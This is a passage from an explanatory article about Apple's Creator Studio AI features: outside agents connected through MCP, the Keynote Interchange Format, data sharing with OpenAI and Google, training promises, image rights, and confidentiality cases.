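6. Keynote makes the changes and reports whether they worked. Claude reads both slides again to make sure.
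7. The manager checks the slides against the ticket file, corrects the layout if necessary and saves the presentation.

One sentence from the manager leads to at least six messages between the programs. The agent is most likely to go wrong in step 4. If the project has a "website test" and a "website text", the agent may give one task the other's date. Keynote can report that it changed the cell, but it cannot detect that the date is wrong, so the manager's check in step 7 is necessary even when every command succeeds.

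The range of actions available to agents looks encouraging in the published tests. Voorhees was "impressed to find a very complete set of features accessible via MCP". The apps share a way of receiving commands, written in JavaScript, and each app adds commands of its own. This should make it easier for an agent to work in more than one app, since it can reuse some commands in both Pages and Numbers.

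Voorhees suggested a workflow that uses all three. An agent could produce invoices in Pages, enter their details in Numbers together with data from a bank or payment processor, and turn the results into slides about revenue. The quoted passage doesn't describe a finished example. An error in an early step would be harder to find than in the single table above, because a wrong amount on an invoice would end up in the spreadsheet and then in the slides.

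Sparks, who had long argued that productivity apps need to adapt to AI agents, also welcomed the feature. But the app must be kept open, which limits what people can automate. A Mac could prepare a report overnight only if someone had left it running with the right app open or had set up the agent to open the app.

### Apple's assistant or the user's own agent

Apple chooses the models for the built-in assistant, while MCP lets users choose their own agent and switch if the results are poor. The following comparison draws on Cornelißen's.

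| | Built-in assistant | Outside agent through MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chosen by Apple, from Apple and OpenAI | Depends on the user's agent |
| Device | Mac, iPhone 15 Pro or later, or iPad with an A17 Pro or M1 chip or later | Mac with Apple silicon |
| System | macOS 27, iOS 27 or iPadOS 27 | macOS 27 |
| Language | US English | No restriction stated |
| Monthly usage limit | Yes | Apple hasn't said |
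| Creator Studio subscription | Required | Required |
| Status | Beta | Beta |

Bergmann's summary of version 16.0 says that both features work only in US English, but the rest of the article mentions this restriction only for the assistant. Cornelißen is probably right, because with MCP the user's agent interprets the request, so a German speaker who already uses Claude in German should be able to continue doing so.

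The assistant is simpler for someone who wants help with one document without setting anything up. An outside agent is better for jobs that combine several sources, such as the presentation and the ticket file. It also lets users give the same task to two models and compare the results.

People can also use a model that runs on their own Mac. Cornelißen thinks this option shares the least data, but that the quality depends heavily on the task. Local models are often good enough for rephrasing or organising a text, but less suitable for slides with a complicated layout.

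MCP, like the assistant, requires a subscription. Bergmann found this in the release notes, and Cornelißen found it on Apple's support page. Before the release, readers could easily have thought that MCP would be free. The day after the announcement, Rijo (2026) wrote in *Apple puts its new Keynote and Pages AI assistant* that the free versions of the apps would not get the assistant, while other AI tools would be able to open and change files on a Mac.

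When Claude edits a presentation, Anthropic runs the model and the user pays Anthropic, while Keynote's part of the work happens on the user's Mac. The usual argument for charging, that AI requests cost Apple money, therefore hardly applies here. Apple did have to develop the feature and will have to maintain it, but that is also true of many features it gives away. Someone who has no use for the other apps might pay Apple $129 a year on top of the cost of an agent.

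One way around this is AppleScript, Apple's language for automating apps, which the Mac versions of Keynote, Pages and Numbers have long supported. A coding agent that can run scripts on a Mac can use it without MCP. AppleScript probably offers fewer actions than a full set of MCP tools, and the agent has to write the scripts correctly, but it may be enough for simple jobs such as replacing the title on every slide.

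Daniel Muñoz, whom Tsai quotes, found it "somewhat infuriating" that large companies now do things for AI agents that they refused for years to do for people with accessibility needs or for human developers. I think this is a fair complaint about what the companies did first. The new access could still help those people, though they would need a subscription. For example, someone who finds a mouse hard to use can now dictate changes to an agent.

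### The Keynote Interchange Format

Apple gave developers one new way to exchange presentations with Keynote that doesn't need a subscription. The Keynote Interchange Format (.keyx) is in beta and open to all users. Keynote can save presentations in this format and open ones made by other programs.

The normal .key format is proprietary and undocumented, as Bergmann explained in October. Developers who wanted to read a Keynote file had to work out its structure themselves, and people who shared presentations with colleagues on Windows usually exported them to PowerPoint first.

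A .keyx file is built on JSON, a common text format for structured data. JSON labels each piece of information, so a slide's title might be written as `"title": "Sales in 2026"` (an invented example). The format suits both programmers and AI models because people can read it, short programs can change it, and language models have been trained on a great deal of it. Apple calls .keyx a bundle format, which means that it looks like one file on a Mac but is really a folder that can also hold things such as pictures.

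Text also helps teams because a program can compare two versions of a file and list the lines that differ. With a JSON-based presentation, a team could find a changed price on slide 12 without looking through every slide, as long as Keynote writes the unchanged parts the same way each time.

An agent that uses MCP needs a Mac with the presentation open in Keynote, whereas a program that writes .keyx doesn't need Keynote until somebody wants to see the slides. Jesse Bunch's post about the new assistants, which Tsai quotes, also mentioned a Python library that lets developers create Keynote documents "on any platform". A company could use it on a server to produce 200 versions of a sales presentation, each with a different customer's name and figures.

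The disadvantage is that the program can't check how Keynote would display the result. A long customer name might run over the edge of a box, and nobody would notice until someone opened the file. An agent connected through MCP could at least query Keynote about the slide after changing it.

Pages and Numbers have no equivalent of .keyx. When Bergmann first wrote about the format in October, Apple had not said which other programs would support it or whether it would preserve animations and transitions. Animations and transitions matter more in Keynote than in many other presentation programs, because people often choose Keynote for its animations.

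Microsoft's PowerPoint format, .pptx, has been an open standard since 2006, and developers have had Python tools for it for many years. Google lets programs create and edit Slides presentations through a programming interface. For a company that already produces PowerPoint files automatically, .keyx is probably not a reason to switch. It is more useful to people who like Keynote and until now had to build every presentation by hand. Before relying on it, they can export an animated presentation to .keyx, reopen it and play both versions to see what is missing.

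## What user data goes to Apple and to OpenAI

When a subscriber uses an OpenAI feature, OpenAI receives the request and any material sent with it, but not the subscriber's name or Apple Account. Apple's *Pages & Privacy* notice, dated 17 November 2026, sets out these rules. The passage refers to features "within Apple Creator Studio", so it very likely covers Logic Pro's assistant too, although Apple's *Logic Pro User Guide for iPad* links to a separate privacy page for that app.

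The notice lists a second outside recipient, Google Cloud. Cornelißen reported that the image features use Gemini, which probably means one of Google's own models. Apple would be unlikely to call Google a third party if it meant Apple's own models, which run on Google's machines under Apple's privacy rules. But Apple doesn't list which features send data to which company, so it remains uncertain who supplies the image tools.

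### What each feature sends

Every request to OpenAI or Google includes the user's time zone, country, device type and language, and the name of the feature. Apple describes the rest only in general terms, as the request and attachments "like contents of a document", so the second column below is mostly inferred from what each feature needs to work.

| Feature | Material it needs | Likely recipient |
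|---|---|---|
| New image | A description and a style | OpenAI in January, now probably Google |
| Change to an existing image | A description and the image | OpenAI in January, now probably Google |
| Generate Fill | A description, the selection and at least part of the photo | Google or Apple |
| Slides from text | The outline | OpenAI |
| Presenter notes | Text from the presentation | Probably OpenAI |
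| Assistant in Keynote, Pages and Numbers | The request and some or all of the open document | OpenAI, Apple or both |
| Assistant in Logic Pro | The request and some information about the project | OpenAI, Apple or both |

Apple says in the notice that users may choose what content to send. They can do this with the image generator, which works from whatever they type, but they have less control with the assistants. Someone who asks Pages to improve a heading on page one may not realise that a salary table on page four could also go to OpenAI. It is safest to assume that the assistant can send anything in the open file.

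Users consent by choosing to use a feature. Apple promises that each feature will indicate that a third party powers it, but doesn't mention asking users before each request, as Siri can before it contacts ChatGPT. Subscribers don't need a ChatGPT account, and Apfelpatient reported early in the year, citing an Apple support document, that the features don't connect to one. Subscribers therefore can't lose Apple's protections by signing in to an account, as they can with ChatGPT in Siri.

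Schools and companies that manage their devices centrally can block outside AI services such as ChatGPT, but Apple confirmed in a Q&A for schools that this restriction doesn't apply to Creator Studio's AI features in Keynote, Pages and Numbers. In February a teacher called this "a compliance gap" in a comment on the page. Nobody can subscribe with an account issued by a school or employer, which narrows the gap, but a teacher with a personal subscription on a school Mac could still send a pupil's report to OpenAI.

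Apple also collects data itself, which in Pages includes the number and types of documents a user creates, the features they use and details of their hardware. Apple stores this data under a random identifier that it doesn't link to the Apple Account, and users can turn off much of the collection on a Mac under Pages > Privacy & Analytics. But Apple does link the subscription to the account, and uses that information to provide the service and send marketing emails.

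### From the app to OpenAI and back

A server on the internet normally sees the IP address of the device that contacts it. Apple says it obscures this address from OpenAI and Google, which means that another machine must pass the request on. Apple doesn't describe this relay for Creator Studio or say who runs it. A request probably travels like this:

1. The app combines the request with the material it needs and encrypts both for the journey.
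2. The relay receives them from the user's address and forwards them from its own. OpenAI also receives the user's approximate location, which Apple says helps to prevent fraud and comply with the law.
3. OpenAI's server decrypts the request, and a model produces an answer.
4. The answer travels back through the relay to the app, which displays it or makes the change.

Apple also has to count the request against the subscriber's usage limit, so it presumably knows which account sent it. Apple doesn't need to read the request to do this, since a count and a rough size would probably be enough, and it already records both for ChatGPT in Siri. It isn't clear whether the Creator Studio relay could read what it forwards.

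The relay hides who sent a request but not what the request contains. If a lawyer asks Pages to shorten a letter that begins with a client's name and address, OpenAI receives both. The relay helps most with requests that are not very sensitive, such as one for a picture of a red bicycle, which reveals almost nothing about the person who made it.

Some of the assistants' work may go to Apple's own models on Private Cloud Compute instead, where Apple can't read it. But users have no obvious way to tell which company's model handled a request, so they have to assume that any request might go to OpenAI.

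### Promises about storage and training

According to Apple's November notice, OpenAI and Google may use the data only to fulfil the request. They must not train their models on it, and they must not store the request or the response unless the law requires it. The contracts that set these obligations are not public.

OpenAI's own promise about user data covers ChatGPT in Apple's integrations. For people without an account, OpenAI says it doesn't store requests or train on them, and processes them only to provide "a safe response" and comply with the law. "Safe" suggests that OpenAI checks requests for prohibited content. Apple doesn't mention such checks for Creator Studio, but OpenAI very likely makes them there too.

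The legal exception can matter in practice. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation lasted until September. OpenAI said the order didn't affect business customers whose agreements ruled out any storage. Apple may have such an agreement, but neither company has said so.

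In January, Apple's Brent Chiu-Watson said that "in no scenario" could content created in Creator Studio be used for training (Malay Mail, 2026). The November terms support this for requests to OpenAI and Google. Apple also says it doesn't train its own foundation models on users' private personal data or their interactions.

Taken literally, though, "in no scenario" is too strong. Apple trains its models partly on public web pages, which its crawler, Applebot, collects. If an illustrator makes a poster in Pixelmator Pro and posts it on a public website, Apple's crawler or another company's could collect it. The promise is much more believable if it covers only work that stays in the apps.

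The terms don't seem to have weakened in November. Apfelpatient's account from early 2026 already included the ban on training. The main visible difference is that Apple now names Google Cloud as well as OpenAI, so more companies may receive subscribers' material under the same rules.

The ban on training is in the privacy notice, not in the subscription's terms and conditions. In the 16 October 2025 version of those terms, Apple reserves the right to change them at any time with immediate effect.

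### How much of the Logic Pro assistant runs on the Mac

In October, Patrick raised the question of how much of the assistant's work happens on the Mac. Apple's later documents don't appear to answer it. The privacy notice explains what happens when a request goes to a third party, but not how often requests go to one.

Nothing Apple has published suggests that the assistant uploads musicians' recordings. A model can rename a track or put a marker at bar 17 using the names and positions of items in the project, without the audio. The names themselves could still reveal something confidential, such as an unannounced collaboration if a track is called "Guest vocal" followed by a famous singer's surname.

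PreSonus, which makes a rival music app, is more specific. *Studio Assistant in Fender Studio Pro 8.1 and Higher* says the company's assistant has access to "limited, non-creative session context" and contacts PreSonus' servers only when the user asks a question. PreSonus also promises not to train AI models on the conversations. Its assistant is a help tool, so it needs less information about a project than one that adds chords and moves parts. Apple probably couldn't promise the same limit on access, but it could publish a list of what its assistant sends.

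Until it does, a musician can get a rough answer from an app that shows how much data each program uploads. A minute of uncompressed stereo sound at CD quality is about 10 megabytes. If a request about a three-minute song uploads only a few kilobytes, it can't contain the recording. A large upload would be harder to interpret, because Logic Pro might be sending something else at the same time.

### Outside agents follow their own rules

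Apple's limits on storage and training cover the features that OpenAI and Google supply through Creator Studio, but not an agent that the user connects through MCP. In the post that Tsai quotes, Jesse Bunch described this as bringing "your own agent". The user's agreement with the agent's provider applies in that case.

If someone connects Claude to Pages, Anthropic receives whatever parts of the document Claude reads. It also knows which account made the request and normally sees the user's IP address, because the request doesn't go through Apple's relay. The user's plan and settings determine whether Anthropic can store the text or train on it. Business plans for AI services usually rule out training, while consumer plans often allow it unless the user opts out.

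MCP can therefore be the least or most private option, depending on where the agent's model runs. An agent that uses a model on the user's own Mac doesn't have to send the document anywhere, but the built-in assistants don't let users choose a local model.

### Rights in generated images

Apple doesn't state in the subscription terms who owns a generated image. In its FAQ, Apple says that projects, including their generated images, "remain licensed in the context of your original creation" after the subscription ends. A designer who puts a generated lighthouse on a poster can therefore cancel the subscription and keep selling the poster. It is less clear whether the designer could sell the lighthouse image on its own.

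The rules for stock material are clearer. Subscribers may use Content Hub pictures in personal and commercial projects, but may not pass them on as standalone files or put them in a logo. If they use a photo of a person to illustrate an unflattering or controversial subject, such as addiction, they must add a note that the picture is illustrative and the person is a model. These rules apply to content owned by Apple or other companies. It is unclear whether that includes images a user generates, so a business that wants a generated shape as its logo should get advice first.

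In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that a written prompt alone doesn't normally give the user enough control to count as the author of the result. If so, the designer may be free to use the lighthouse but unable to stop a competitor from copying it. If the designer makes substantial changes by hand in Pixelmator Pro, copyright could protect those changes.

Under the terms, users guarantee that they have the rights to everything they put into the AI features. An illustrator who uploads another artist's drawing and asks for a variation could easily break this guarantee. Users also must not knowingly generate material that infringes someone else's rights, and Apple tells them to check the results for accuracy before using or sharing them.

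Apple doesn't appear to have said whether it labels generated images. It watermarks premium Content Hub images for people without a subscription, but that watermark identifies unpaid use of stock pictures, not AI-generated images. Since 2024 OpenAI has added Content Credentials, a signed record of how a picture was made, to images from its own services. Google puts an invisible watermark in many of its generated images. A Creator Studio image could contain either, but Content Credentials often disappear when someone takes a screenshot or saves the file in another format. Keeping their own record would be safer for designers who have to disclose their use of AI.

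### Creators' objection to the training data

With the bundle that TechCrunch called Creator Studio Pro in January, Apple was selling AI to professions where many people are angry about it. *With Apple’s new Creator Studio Pro, AI is a tool to aid* mentions the backlash and lawsuits from artists whose work AI companies used to train models that can then imitate their style. Apple responded that its tools take over tedious tasks and leave the creative work to people.

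Neither this nor the promise not to train on subscribers' work really answers the objection. An illustrator may welcome that promise and still object that OpenAI trained its models on drawings from the last ten years.

Apple gives a fuller answer for its own models, which it says it trains on licensed, synthetic and publicly available material. It also says that web publishers can tell Applebot not to use their sites for training. But artists may not have agreed to the use of their publicly available work. Only the person or company running a website can opt out, which is of little use to an illustrator whose pictures appear on other people's sites. Opting out is also too late for work that a company has already used.

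OpenAI has argued since 2024 that training on public web material is fair use under US law, which allows some copying without permission. It also offers publishers an opt-out and has paid some for licences. Its best argument is that a model learns general patterns from a huge number of works and normally doesn't reproduce any one work. The artists' best reply is that the resulting model competes with them for commissions, whether or not it copies a particular picture.

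Apple's own terms give the artists some support. They bar subscribers from using Content Hub pictures to train, test or evaluate AI models. Apple and its suppliers evidently think a picture's owner should be able to refuse this use, which is what the artists are asking for.

### An editor with a confidentiality agreement

Suppose a freelance editor is making a launch film for an unannounced phone. The editor has signed an agreement not to show the footage, or reveal anything about the phone, to any third party without the client's written consent.

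Most of the work in Final Cut Pro happens on the device, including Transcript Search, Visual Search, Generate Captions and Auto Mask. Logic Pro also analyzes new sounds on the device.

The editor can generate a background picture from a description unrelated to the phone, such as "a mountain road at dawn", but describing the phone's unusual hinge would disclose it. Generate Fill is also unsuitable for a still from the film, because at least part of the picture may go to Google. Super Resolution is fine, since it runs on the device.

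For questions about compressors or reverb, the editor can open an empty Logic Pro project before using the assistant, so that it has no confidential track names to send. For the client presentation, the editor should write the slides by hand or connect an agent that runs entirely on the Mac, because both the slide generator and the Keynote assistant could send details of the phone to OpenAI.

Image Playground now sends descriptions to Private Cloud Compute. Apple can't read them there, but they do leave the Mac, and some agreements forbid any use of outside servers, however secure.

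If the editor needs the assistant, it would be sensible to ask the client for written permission that names both OpenAI and Google, and to attach Apple's current privacy notice. The client may well agree, given the ban on training. Using the assistant without permission would break the agreement, even if OpenAI deleted the request immediately.
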